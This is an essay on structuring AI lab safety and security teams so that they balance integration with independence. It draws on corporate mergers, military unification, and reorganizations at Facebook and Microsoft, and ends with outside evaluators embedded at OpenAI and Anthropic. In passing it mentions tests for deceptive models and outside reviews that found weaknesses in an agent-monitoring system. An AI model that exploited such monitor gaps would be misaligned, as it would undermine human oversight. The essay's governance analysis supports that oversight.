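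The studies also use share prices and profits, which reflect harm to the bank and its owners but would be poor measures of safety at an AI lab. A model that helped someone attack a hospital might cost the lab little, and a catastrophe that nobody had foreseen would not affect its share price until it happened. Even with many years of a lab's financial results, researchers couldn't repeat these studies on the dangers that most worry safety staff.

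### Does it matter whom the security chief reports to?

Many companies put the chief information security officer under the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems. The information officer wants those systems to work, cost little and be ready on time, while the security officer may want to shut one down for repair. Surveys by companies that sell security products often find that security chiefs would prefer to report to someone else. These surveys are weak evidence, because the sellers have an interest in flattering their customers and the respondents may be hoping for a promotion.

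The most relevant peer-reviewed study, *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes* (Steinbart, Raschke, Gal and colleagues, 2018), addresses the question indirectly. It examined how well auditors and security staff worked together, and found that the relationship was better where the security chief reported outside the information technology department. Companies with better relationships also reported more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents caused serious harm.

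Finding more incidents is probably a good sign, but it doesn't mean that a company suffers fewer. A company that detects 12 of 20 intrusions is better protected than one that detects 4 of 20, yet it reports three times as many. It is hard to tell from the study whether a company looks harder for intrusions or is attacked more often. The study also doesn't show that moving the security chief would reduce the number of successful attacks. It suggests that a separate line helps people find problems, but whether it helps fix them remains open.

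A security chief who reports to the information officer may even get some repairs done faster, because the engineers who make them work in the same department. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 fits this, since a product executive could move his own engineers to security work immediately, though he could also move them back.

The findings on security should be the easiest to apply to AI labs, because a lab's security staff do much the same work as those at other companies and can follow established standards. Guarding a system against the lab's own models is newer, though, and no study of ordinary companies covers it.

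### Settled standards and outside regulators

Checkers in these industries usually apply standards set outside their organisation, and someone outside it can act on a violation. Safety staff at an AI lab lack both. The table shows where the standards come from and who can act.

| Field | What the checker compares the work with | Outside body that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | A licensed design and written quality requirements | The NRC, which licenses plants |
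| Aircraft | An approved design and federal safety rules | The FAA, which can ground aircraft and limit production |
| Banks | Capital rules and the bank's own limits | Banking supervisors |
| Space shuttle | NASA's own requirements, which it could waive | No regulator with power over launches |
| AI labs in the United States | Mostly the lab's own safety policy | No agency that licenses models |

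AI labs most resemble NASA, because they set their own requirements and can change them, as Anthropic has repeatedly done with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Every revision may have been justified, since the dangers are new and the first version of a rule is often wrong. But if executives can rewrite the threshold for a dangerous model, a safety officer who reports to the lab's board can enforce only the threshold those executives choose. The Columbia board's proposal would let someone who isn't responsible for the launch date decide whether to change the threshold.

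AI labs lack a strong regulator, which makes internal independence both more valuable and harder to keep. The FAA could catch some of what Boeing's own staff missed. It could also hold the company to its promises for years, as it did when it limited 737 production after the panel blew out. If a lab's internal testers miss a flaw or are overruled, customers may be the next to find it.

NASA had no such regulator, and it repeatedly strengthened its safety staff after accidents, then let them weaken when budgets were tight. A lab could easily do the same, so its safety budget two or three years after an incident will be better evidence of independence than the organization chart it draws up just afterwards.

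## Does merging rival organisations end their rivalry?

Some Boeing engineers kept reporting to their old supervisors after a reorganisation gave them new ones. A merger raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because both groups bring their own habits. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer tested in a laboratory how much trouble such habits cause when the two groups have no other reason for conflict.

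### A merger in the laboratory

Each "firm" in the experiment was a pair of students who had the same 16 pictures of offices. In every round the experimenters showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a certain order. The manager described them, and the other student, the employee, had to pick them out in that order. Both earned more the faster they finished.

Over 20 rounds, each pair developed a private language. One pair started with a long description of three people, two computers, some charts and a woman with short blond hair, and ended up just saying "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

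The experimenters then merged the pairs. One manager now described the pictures to two employees at once, a familiar partner and a newcomer from the other pair. The average time initially jumped to 130 seconds. It was 111 seconds over the first five rounds after the merger and 61 over the next five, compared with 52 in the last rounds before it. The familiar partner slowed down too. Groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person was not the cause.

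Before the merger, four people took 52 seconds to solve two sets of pictures, or 208 seconds of labour. Afterwards, three people did the same job, using about 333 seconds of labour a round at first and 183 later. The merger saved labour from the sixth round, but at that pace the merged firm would have needed about 20 more rounds to make up for the extra labour used in the early ones.

Participants did not expect this. Before the merger, they saw both pairs' times and forecast how long the merged firm would take. Their forecasts averaged 69 seconds, but the actual average over ten rounds was 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic.

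They also tended to blame each other. Employees from the acquired pair gave their old manager an average of 6.7 out of 9 for ability and their new one 4.8. Members of the acquiring pair agreed that the newcomer had the harder task, but gave him lower marks on average than they gave each other. With only 11 mergers, some of these differences could be due to chance.

Safety and security staff in an AI lab may also use the same term differently. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Critical" describes how dangerous a model's abilities are, while security engineers usually use "critical" for a software vulnerability that must be fixed at once. A manager who takes over both teams may need to respond quite differently depending on which team uses the word.

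This kind of trouble should fade with practice, as it mostly did among the students. Weber and Camerer suspected that managers who could dismiss newcomers would do so too soon, because they wouldn't foresee how much easier communication would become. OpenAI's 2026 merger may look worse in its first few months than it is, for the same reason.

A consultant told Weber and Camerer that he gave newly merged staff a task new to both sides, so that neither could insist on its old way of working. Weber and Camerer's experiment did not test this remedy. Google Brain and DeepMind did something similar when they started building Gemini together before their merger.

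The students had no separate budgets or careers to protect, and the manager earned the average of what the two employees earned. Real mergers add conflicts of interest that the students did not have. Weber and Camerer cite a study of American takeovers in which the acquired businesses' operating income had averaged 11.5 per cent of assets before the takeover. Afterwards it was 3 percentage points lower than it would probably have been without the takeover. But takeovers can disappoint for many other reasons, including that the buyer bought the wrong company.

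### Old friends at Cisco

Until August 2001, the networking equipment maker Cisco had three lines of business, each serving a different kind of customer. James Richardson, who had led one of them, told the trade magazine CRN that this structure encouraged the three heads to compete and rewarded him for selling his own line's products. The lines also duplicated each other's work, which became harder to afford when the internet boom ended.

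In 2001 Cisco replaced its three lines of business with 11 technology groups under a single chief development officer. John Chambers, the chief executive, said that good teamwork required "a single point of decision-making" to allocate resources. After the change, none of the three heads had a line of business to defend. One left, another took over four of the new groups, and the third, Richardson, became head of marketing.

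The danger was that engineers would neglect customers. A telephone company building a network needs routing, optical and switching equipment that work together, but the new structure put these in separate groups. Ranjay Gulati and Phanish Puranam (2009) used the case in *Renewal Through Reorganization* to explain how an old informal organisation can make up for what a new formal one neglects, which they called "compensatory fit".

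After Cisco reorganised, people who had served the same customers kept cooperating across the new boundaries. The new structure encouraged them to share technology and their old ties helped them look after customers, so for a while the company got some of both. London Business School's *When to change for change's sake* recommends reorganising to get this benefit and doing it again when the old ties weaken, though employees may dislike having to relearn whom to contact.

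Gulati and Puranam also built a small game-theory model of when this works. The informal organisation must already be powerful, and the company must gain a lot from having both kinds of behaviour. If these conditions no longer hold, performance may fall and the company may have to reorganise again.

Adam Kleinbaum and Toby Stuart argue that old ties that survive a reorganisation help people coordinate but make the company slower to change. Tuck School of Business' *Corporations Change, But Networks Say How Fast* reports that USA Today put its new online division on a separate floor in the 1990s because managers feared that print journalists would sabotage it. The move cut many of the old ties, which Kleinbaum and Stuart argue helped the company adapt to the internet.

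Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman gave a less favourable account of the same case in Harvard Business Review in 2004. The newspaper and its separate online division competed for money, and the newspaper's staff had little reason to help the division. Around 2000 the publisher kept the units separate but made their leaders meet every day, and replaced bonuses based on each unit's results with bonuses based on the results of all the units. If this account is right, separation protected the online division from the newspaper's habits but did not end their competition for resources, so the publisher had to change the pay as well.

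Researchers writing for INSEAD Knowledge studied 884 working relationships among 96 partners of a consulting firm about 18 months after a large reorganisation. Close personal relationships survived the change, while professional ones that were closely connected to the firm's wider network were more likely to change to match the new structure. A tester who moves into a research organisation may therefore keep a good friend in security but lose touch with the other people she used to consult.

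Cisco relied on friendship only briefly. IT World Canada reported that within about a year the company created a chief technology officer post for telephone and internet companies, one of the customer groups it had stopped organising around. It later set up management councils to coordinate across departments, which its old structure had partly done. By 2011 there were nine councils, and Burt (2011), in *Cisco Reorganizes Sales, Services, Management Units*, reported that Cisco was cutting them to three to simplify its management.

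The case shows how a merger could end a rivalry between executives while keeping their divisions' strengths. But it is one company's history, and the 2001 market collapse gave everyone at Cisco an unusually good reason to cooperate. A young AI lab may also lack the strong informal organisation that compensatory fit requires, especially if many of its staff have joined recently or are about to leave.

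### Who commands the American armed forces?

Military services are a harder test of merging than company departments, because their members often spend a whole career in one service and each service has its own traditions, schools and weapons. The United States has been trying to make its services work together since the Second World War, when the Army and Navy ran largely separate campaigns across the Pacific.

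The National Security Act of 1947 turned the Army's air arm into a third service, the Air Force, and put a secretary of defense above all three. As secretary of the Navy, James Forrestal had argued for keeping the new post weak, but soon after becoming the first secretary of defense, he asked for more power.

Congress gave the post more authority in 1949, but the rivalry did not ease that year. In April Forrestal's successor, who managed both services, cancelled a large aircraft carrier five days after construction began, while the Air Force kept its new long-range bomber, the B-36. His decision settled who got the money, but the Navy took the dispute to Congress. Admirals attacked the bomber before a congressional committee in what newspapers called the revolt of the admirals, and the Navy's top officer lost his job.

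Command of forces in the field changed more slowly. In 1958 Congress took the military services out of the formal chain of command and had regional commanders answer to the secretary of defense. But the services kept much of their influence because they trained and equipped the troops and decided the officers' careers. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force and Navy divided North Vietnam into zones and mostly bombed them separately.

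Two operations in the 1980s added to the pressure for reform. Eight servicemen died in a 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, for which units from different services had trained largely apart. Three years later, Army and Marine units invading Grenada had trouble talking to each other and to ships offshore because their radios and procedures did not match. Poor planning and bad luck contributed to both failures, so a clearer chain of command would not necessarily have prevented them.

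The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 strengthened the regional commanders' authority over the forces assigned to them from every service. It also made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser. Previously the service chiefs had advised as a committee, which tended to produce statements vague enough for all of them to sign.

In the 1991 Gulf War, one general commanded the whole operation and one air commander planned most of the bombing. Still, the Navy's ships couldn't receive the air commander's long daily orders electronically, so aircraft flew printed copies to the carriers. The campaign was far better coordinated than the one in Vietnam, though the commanders also had months to prepare and a much weaker enemy.

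### Promotions, budgets and doctrine

The people who drafted the act thought that command would not change much unless officers' career incentives changed too. A 1985 Senate staff report, *Defense Organization: The Need for Change*, explained why able officers avoided jobs on the joint staff, which worked for all the services. An officer might spend two or three years there, but his own service would decide his next promotion, and it had little reason to reward someone who had argued against its interests.

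Goldwater-Nichols made joint experience a normal requirement for promotion to general or admiral. It also directed the services to promote officers from the joint staff at least as often as those from their own headquarters. This gave ambitious officers a practical reason to spend time working with other services. Change still took years, because officers needed time to serve in the new jobs and the services made wide use of the exceptions the law allowed.

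A tester whose research manager writes her annual review is in much the same position as an officer on the joint staff before 1986. A lab could copy the American law by requiring people who want to run research or product to spend a year in safety or security first, and guaranteeing that the year won't hurt their careers.

Budgets changed much less. The services still draw up their own budgets, which the secretary reviews, and they still buy most of their own equipment. From the mid-1970s until the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, each department's share of the money usually moved by only a few percentage points. The needs of three organisations are unlikely to stay in such stable proportions for so long, so the stable shares were probably due in part to a wish to avoid fights.

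Special operations, such as hostage rescues, were the one important exception. None of the services regarded them as its main job, and Congress doubted that the services would fund them properly. When Congress created a joint command for these forces in 1987, it gave the command its own budget for specialised equipment and training, though the services went on promoting most of its officers. Congress evidently thought that a commander who had to ask the Army for helicopters would not get enough of them. The Superalignment team made a similar complaint about chips.

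Doctrine changed slowest. The 1986 act made the chairman responsible for joint doctrine, and staff wrote manuals on how the services should fight together. But RAND analyst Carl Builder argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that each service had a lasting personality, which shaped what it bought and how it imagined the next war. The Air Force, for example, was devoted to aircraft and advanced technology.

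In March 2002, more than 15 years after the act, an Army general planned a large battle in Afghanistan. He later complained about the air support, and Air Force officers replied that the planners had brought them in far too late. By then the services shared a commander, a set of manuals and many officers with joint experience, but they still disagreed about whether the Air Force was there to support the troops or to be a partner in planning the battle.

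### Is rivalry between services useful?

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, thought the reformers were too keen on cooperation. He argued in the 1990s that competition between services helps civilian leaders because each service has a reason to expose the others' weaknesses. Services that get along may agree to divide the money and keep quiet about each other's failures. The stable budget shares fit this argument, and so do the 1949 hearings, in which the admirals gave Congress a much more critical view of the B-36 than the Air Force would have.

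Competition can also produce better weapons. In the 1950s the Air Force had bombers and was developing long-range missiles. The Navy wanted a part in nuclear deterrence and developed Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch from underwater. An enemy might have destroyed airfields in a surprise attack, but would have had great difficulty finding the submarines. Owen Cote, also at MIT, credited rivalry between the services with encouraging this innovation.

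Polaris's success makes duplication easy to defend, but in the same decade the Army and Air Force developed two medium-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor, that did almost the same job. The country also needed someone above the services who could compare the results and stop the weaker project. A shared manager is well placed to do that if she hasn't already made everyone agree.

In an AI lab, safety and security teams could each test whether a coding agent leaks passwords and compete to find the most flaws. A manager who merged the teams to save money would lose the second set of tests. Competition would be less useful if the teams hid methods from each other or exaggerated flaws to win a bigger budget. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for opposed advocates has the same limitation.

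### Canada abolishes its services

Canada went much further than the United States. In the early 1960s its Army, Navy and Air Force coordinated their work through about 200 standing committees. Paul Hellyer, the defence minister, thought the three services were preparing for different wars, and he wanted to spend less on administration and more on equipment. In 1964 he replaced the three service chiefs with one chief of the defence staff. On 1 February 1968 the services legally ceased to exist and became a single force, the Canadian Armed Forces.

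Several senior officers resigned over the plan, and Hellyer dismissed an admiral who opposed it. The new force had one rank structure and soon a common green uniform, and its command had changed as much as legislation could change it.

The minister could now set one defence budget without bargaining among three chiefs. But the expected money for new equipment did not appear in the following years, and the share of the budget available for it fell, partly because the next government froze defence spending. It is therefore hard to know how much unification saved, or whether a smaller budget absorbed any savings.

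The merger changed some careers much more than others. Clerks, doctors and supply officers could work at a naval base and later with an army brigade, and they still can. Most infantry officers, sailors and pilots still spent their careers among people who did the same work. They shared a uniform but learned little about each other's jobs, and had little need to.

The old divisions came back gradually. The navy and army had largely survived inside the new force as Maritime Command and Mobile Command, while several commands shared the aircraft. In 1975 most aviation moved into a new Air Command, so Canada again had something very like three services. Separate uniforms returned in the 1980s. In 2011 the government restored the names Royal Canadian Navy, Canadian Army and Royal Canadian Air Force.

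These reversals were only partial, and Canada still has one force in law, one chief of the defence staff and common support trades. Some of the changes were also political. Uniforms and royal names were popular with veterans and the governments that restored them, so their return is weak evidence that the single force had fought or planned badly. Daniel Gosselin, a Canadian general who has written on this history, described it as a long tug of war between unification and the idea of strong separate services.

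Canada's experience suggests that a merger can last where people do similar work and fail to take hold where they don't. Safety and security testers who attack models might fit quite easily into one team. Staff who guard a lab's buildings and researchers who study how models reason probably have as little daily work in common as submarine officers and tank commanders.

### Facebook disperses its security team

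Facebook, now Meta, broke up a central security team instead of merging two rival teams. Its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, had pressed the company to be more open about Russian interference on its service. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that other managers had taken over his daily duties the previous December. His team had shrunk from 120 people to three as the others moved to the product and infrastructure divisions, according to a summary by Dark Reading (2018).

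Stamos denied that he had stopped working. The Washington Examiner (2018) quoted him as writing that his role had changed and that he was spending more time on new security risks and elections. Facebook said he was still its chief security officer. Fortune (2018) reported that in May the company placed security in a new group that also covered advertising and growth, under the former head of the growth team.

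Facebook did not replace Stamos when he left in August. According to Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018), the company explained that it had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in other teams earlier that year. The Daily Beast summarised a New York Times report that he left because of disagreements about how much to disclose and about the reorganisation.

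The security staff, like Meta's Responsible AI specialists after 2023, could now see products earlier. But the company no longer had a senior executive who worked only on security and could take objections to the company's top leadership. Stamos, who had held that role, had written in a memo to colleagues that the company needed to "deprioritize short-term growth and revenue". That would be harder to write for an executive inside a group responsible for growth.

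On 28 September 2018, less than two months after Stamos left, Facebook disclosed that attackers had stolen the digital keys to tens of millions of accounts. The flaw they used dated from a July 2017 change to the company's video software, when the central team still existed, so breaking up the team did not create it. Dispersing the team might have made the flaw harder to find or helped engineers notice the attack, but nobody outside the company can compare what happened with what the old team would have done.

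Facebook later restructured part of its security team again, displacing more than two dozen employees. It said it was investing in automatic detection and that the team as a whole was still growing, according to ITPro's *Facebook restructures security teams, displacing over 2 dozen employees*.

### Was Civic Integrity disbanded or integrated?

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, a team of about 300 that worked on elections and politics. Its members joined Central Integrity, a larger organisation under vice-president Guy Rosen, according to internal memos described in Heath's *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. In this merger, people who checked harmful content joined other checkers rather than people who built products.

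Frances Haugen, a member of the team who later gave internal documents to the press and the US authorities, told TIME that by "basically dissolving our community", Facebook had betrayed people who sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. Rosen replied in the same article that the company had integrated the team rather than disbanding it, so that methods developed for elections could also help with other subjects, such as health.

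Both descriptions could be accurate. A specialist who moves from elections to health may use the same methods and do more good there, but her old team still loses her. Haugen was also describing a group of people who trusted each other and shared a sense of purpose, which an organisation chart doesn't show. At Cisco, similar ties helped people work across a new structure. Haugen's account suggests that a reorganisation can instead convince people that the company no longer values the work that brought them together.

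On 6 January 2021, about five weeks after the change, a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Rosen (2021) wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company's election strategy had always been meant to last until the inauguration and that temporary measures were only a small part of it. He held the people who took part in the attack responsible. The timing doesn't prove that breaking up the team made the attack more likely, since the president and others had been spreading claims of a stolen election for weeks, on many services. To judge the change, researchers would need to know which decisions the old team would have made differently in those five weeks.

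By 2022 the core election team had also dispersed. About 60 people worked mainly on elections and others divided their time, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. Some of this decline would be normal after a presidential election. But the dispersal shows how a priority can fade after integration without anyone deciding to abandon it, because specialists' new managers also have other work for them.

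### Microsoft moves security out, then back in

Microsoft created its Trustworthy Computing group after Bill Gates told all staff in January 2002 that security had to come before new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months that year to train engineers and look for flaws. The group later managed company-wide security rules for developing software.

In September 2014 Microsoft broke up the group during a round of layoffs. Much of it moved into the division that sold cloud services and business software, and some of its privacy and policy work moved to the legal department. Scott Charney, who led the group, wrote that he had designed the change. He said the staff would be closer to the engineers and would keep their responsibility for the company-wide rules. He denied that Microsoft had become less committed to security.

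Nine years later, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a secret key from 2016, which let them forge proof that a user had signed in. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major cyberattacks, reported that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

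One detail in the board's report resembles the disputes in AI labs. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Customers notice an outage at once, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. Microsoft had no automatic system to replace the keys or warn staff that one was too old.

The board criticised Microsoft's controls and culture rather than the 2014 reorganisation. Microsoft issued the key two years after the break-up and stopped replacing such keys five years later. A strong central group might have insisted on a better procedure, but it would have faced the same customers who were angry about the outage, and the old group's methods might no longer have worked for a much larger cloud business.

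ProPublica published more direct evidence of conflict in June 2024. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he had spent years warning colleagues about a weakness in one of its sign-in products, which Russian hackers later exploited. He said product managers resisted a fix partly because they feared losing government business. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority and that its security response team took every issue seriously. Even if Harris is right, we can't tell from his account whether Microsoft handled such warnings better before 2014.

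That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft had already announced deputy chief information security officers for its product groups, who would oversee security work together with the engineering teams. By September there were 13 of them, and they sat on a council with the central security chief. The company also tied part of its top executives' bonuses to security and said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the effort.

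Both arrangements put specialists close to product engineers, so the deputies are not a simple reversal of the 2014 decision. The later arrangement added a council led by the central security chief and gave the executives above the engineers a financial reason to listen. Microsoft made all these changes at about the same time and under heavy pressure from its largest customer, the US government. If its security improves, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the deputies, the bonuses or the engineers were responsible.

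### What changed, and how fast?

The armed forces have published far more about their budgets and promotions than the technology companies have, so the last four rows are based on much less evidence.

| Case | Changed quickly | Changed slowly | Changed little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory merger | Who worked together | Shared language, over several rounds | Lower marks for members of the other pair, at least by the end |
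| Cisco, 2001 | Executives' jobs and control of engineering resources | Staff's ties to former colleagues | The need to coordinate around customers |
| United States after 1947 | A secretary above the services | The secretary's authority, which Congress increased in 1949 and 1958 | The services' control of careers and their separate doctrines |
| United States after 1986 | Command in wartime | Promotion, joint experience and joint doctrine | The services' control of most budgets |
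| Canada, 1968 | Command, legal status and the defence budget | The return of an air command, separate uniforms and old names | The separate careers and outlook of most sailors, soldiers and pilots |
| Facebook security, 2018 | Managers and daily place of work | Not known | Not known |
| Facebook Civic Integrity, 2020 | Managers and team membership | The number of people working mainly on elections, which had fallen by 2022 | The dispute over whether the team still existed |
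| Microsoft, 2014 | Managers of the central security staff | Not known | Formal responsibility for company-wide security rules, according to Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Deputies in product groups and executives' bonus terms | Security culture, if the reforms succeed | Too early to tell |

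## Which arrangements combine integration and independence?

A reorganisation changes who gives orders long before it changes pay, promotion or how people see their jobs. A lab doesn't have to give one manager control over orders, pay and promotion. For example, a tester can work with the product team every day while the head of safety decides her pay, the board protects her budget and a rule lets her halt a launch for a few days.

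### The three lines model

The best-known scheme for dividing authority in this way comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. It published the scheme in 2013 and revised it in 2020, as Jonas Schuett notes in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The scheme's three lines are the managers who run the work, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors who report on both to the board.

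The specialists can work closely with the managers, and the 2020 version allows the same person to do some of both jobs. Only the auditors have to be independent of management. A lab that puts its safety team under research could therefore still follow the model, as long as its auditors report to the board. But the lab would then rely on its auditors for independent oversight, and they don't test models themselves.

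Schuett applied the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Research and product managers would be responsible for the risks of what they build, and risk, safety and legal staff would advise them. He thought this could reveal risks that nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. At OpenAI, researchers altered the closed environments in which they tested models, and the company did not always check the altered versions for weaknesses. If someone had listed who was responsible for each risk, they might have noticed that nobody was responsible for this one.

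In the coding agent example, the product manager would be accountable for the stolen passwords, and the tester would advise him. A few months later, an auditor might pick ten launches and check whether every serious finding had reached the person who approved that launch.

Banks have used the scheme for years, with mixed results. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that it had blurred responsibility, created a false sense of security and become largely a box-ticking exercise. Traders could assume that risk staff would stop a bad deal, but the risk staff often lacked the authority to do so. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made similar criticisms in 2015 and proposed adding external auditors and bank supervisors to the scheme.

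The scheme can also duplicate work, which is worthwhile only when the groups look for flaws in different ways. If two groups each catch 80 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, together they catch 96 per cent. But if both use the same test, they miss the same flaws, and the second check adds nothing.

Box-ticking is probably a greater danger in AI labs than in banks. An auditor can easily confirm that a lab ran its deception test on the date it claims, but judging whether the test would catch a deceptive model is much harder. Auditors who can't judge that will tend to check only that the test was run.

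### Embedded staff with an outside manager

If the head of safety sets an embedded tester's pay and decides her promotions, the product manager can't punish her for an unwelcome finding. He should still have some say in her review, because he knows whether she explains problems clearly and finishes on time. The lab could ask him about those things but not about whether she delayed a launch.

The deputy security chiefs in Microsoft's product groups are in a similar position. So are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who have offices at the plants they inspect but work for the government. The commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because inspectors could become friends with the staff they see every day.

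A lab could move its embedded testers every year or two for the same reason, though it would lose some of their knowledge of the product each time. The testers also need regular contact with each other, or they may end up sharing the product team's view of which flaws matter. An outside manager can't make the product team welcome them. If engineers start settling things in a chat group that the testers can't see, the testers are still independent but lose their early access.

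### Seven powers a lab can assign

A lab that wants to protect its checkers can assign each of these powers separately. The table uses safety staff as the example, but most of it applies to security staff too.

| Power | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and promotion, set by the head of safety | A tester softens a finding because the builder writes her review | Product managers find it harder to correct a slow or unhelpful tester |
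| Headcount, set by the chief executive or board | A product manager cuts testing by paying for fewer testers | Testers may be idle while another team is short of people |
| A guaranteed computing budget | Nobody runs a test because research needs the chips | Chips may stand unused |
| Access to models during training | Testers find a flaw when it is too late to retrain | More people could leak or lose secrets |
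| A launch veto | The product team wins an argument by waiting for the launch date | Some sound models come out late |
| Written dissent | Managers tone down an objection as they pass it up | Staff spend time writing, and a court may later obtain what they wrote |
| Escalation to the board | The chief executive ignores a warning | Directors may lack the time or knowledge to judge it |

The computing budget needs exact wording, as the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent showed. A lab might guarantee its safety team 5 per cent of the total time available each month on all its chips. If the team uses only 3 per cent, research teams can borrow the other 2 per cent and return it within a day when the safety team asks. The lab would lose little beyond some interrupted experiments.

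Giving testers access to a model is more of a security risk than an expense. If a tester can copy the model's weights, an intruder who takes over her account can too. But testers can do most of their work by sending the model questions and reading its answers and training records, so the lab can give them early access without letting them copy the weights.

A permanent veto is probably too strong for an individual tester, who bears none of the consequences of delay. The lab could let her order a two-day hold, after which the launch would go ahead unless a risk officer confirmed the hold. The officer's hold would last until the officer lifted it or the chief executive overruled it in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already approves releases, though the company's policy does not describe a hold of this kind.

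NASA has a formal procedure for written dissent. Staff who disagree with a decision can either accept it and support it fully or ask for a higher review. For a review, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons in a document they both sign, and the matter goes to the next level of management. Because the dissenter has signed the document, the managers in between can't shorten a finding such as "3 leaks in 100 trials" to "rare".

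Staff can escalate to a board only if they still have their jobs when it hears them. OpenAI had already dismissed the three researchers when they wrote the open letter to its board that Financial Express described. Mikita Balesni had evidently been able to reach a board member before his dismissal. But he lacked a clear rule that such contacts were safe, and no body outside the managers' control had to hear his case before the company dismissed him.

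These powers depend on each other. A risk officer who has a veto but no access to the model must rely on what the builders tell her. A tester who has access but no career protection may understate a flaw she finds. If a lab will assign only two of the seven powers, access during training and outside control of pay are probably the best choice, because without them the person with the veto may never hear of the flaw. They also cost much less than delayed launches. For the most dangerous models I would add the veto, because a lab can still ignore the warnings it hears.

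### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers used to work mostly without access to the labs' internal operations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described how outsiders tested the company's models to confirm its claims or add to the evidence for them. After the Hugging Face attack, critics wanted outsiders to also see how the labs trained and monitored their models.

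On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, welcomed the commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the labs' decisions.

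OpenAI had already tried this arrangement on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and later said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

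Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes it as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can remove some details.

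In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Apollo's terms, which Zvi quoted at length, with the two earlier arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, escorted on site | 6, with their own office space | 6, for four months |
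| What they can see | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| Main limits | Devices had to stay on the premises | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to Slack; OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons |
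| What they can publish | A broad summary, without disclosing what OpenAI removed | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions whose effect they can explain |

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved can approach the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This requirement would probably make an engineer hesitate to bring them a complaint about her manager.

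OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism. They give assessors less access than an employee has, since an employee can read Slack and talk to whomever she likes.

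The labs have reasons to be cautious about evaluators, who may later work for a rival and may be easier for an intruder to attack than the lab. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had not reached sensitive information. The protocols listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the concern about rivals.

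Labs keep some information secret that evaluators need as evidence. Anthropic withholds model architecture because it thinks the risk of a leak is high, Hindustan Times reported. But the architecture partly determines whether people can read a model's reasoning, the question Balesni and his colleagues wanted the labs to settle together. METR can test how readable a finished model's reasoning is, but without the architecture it would have more trouble warning that the next design will make reasoning less readable.

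Evaluators also need to be independent enough to disagree with the lab. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help. It still depends on the labs for access, and a lab can choose another evaluator next year. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

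There is some evidence that an evaluator can disagree in public and keep its access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, after reading unpublished passages and a draft of an internal review, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR much wider access.

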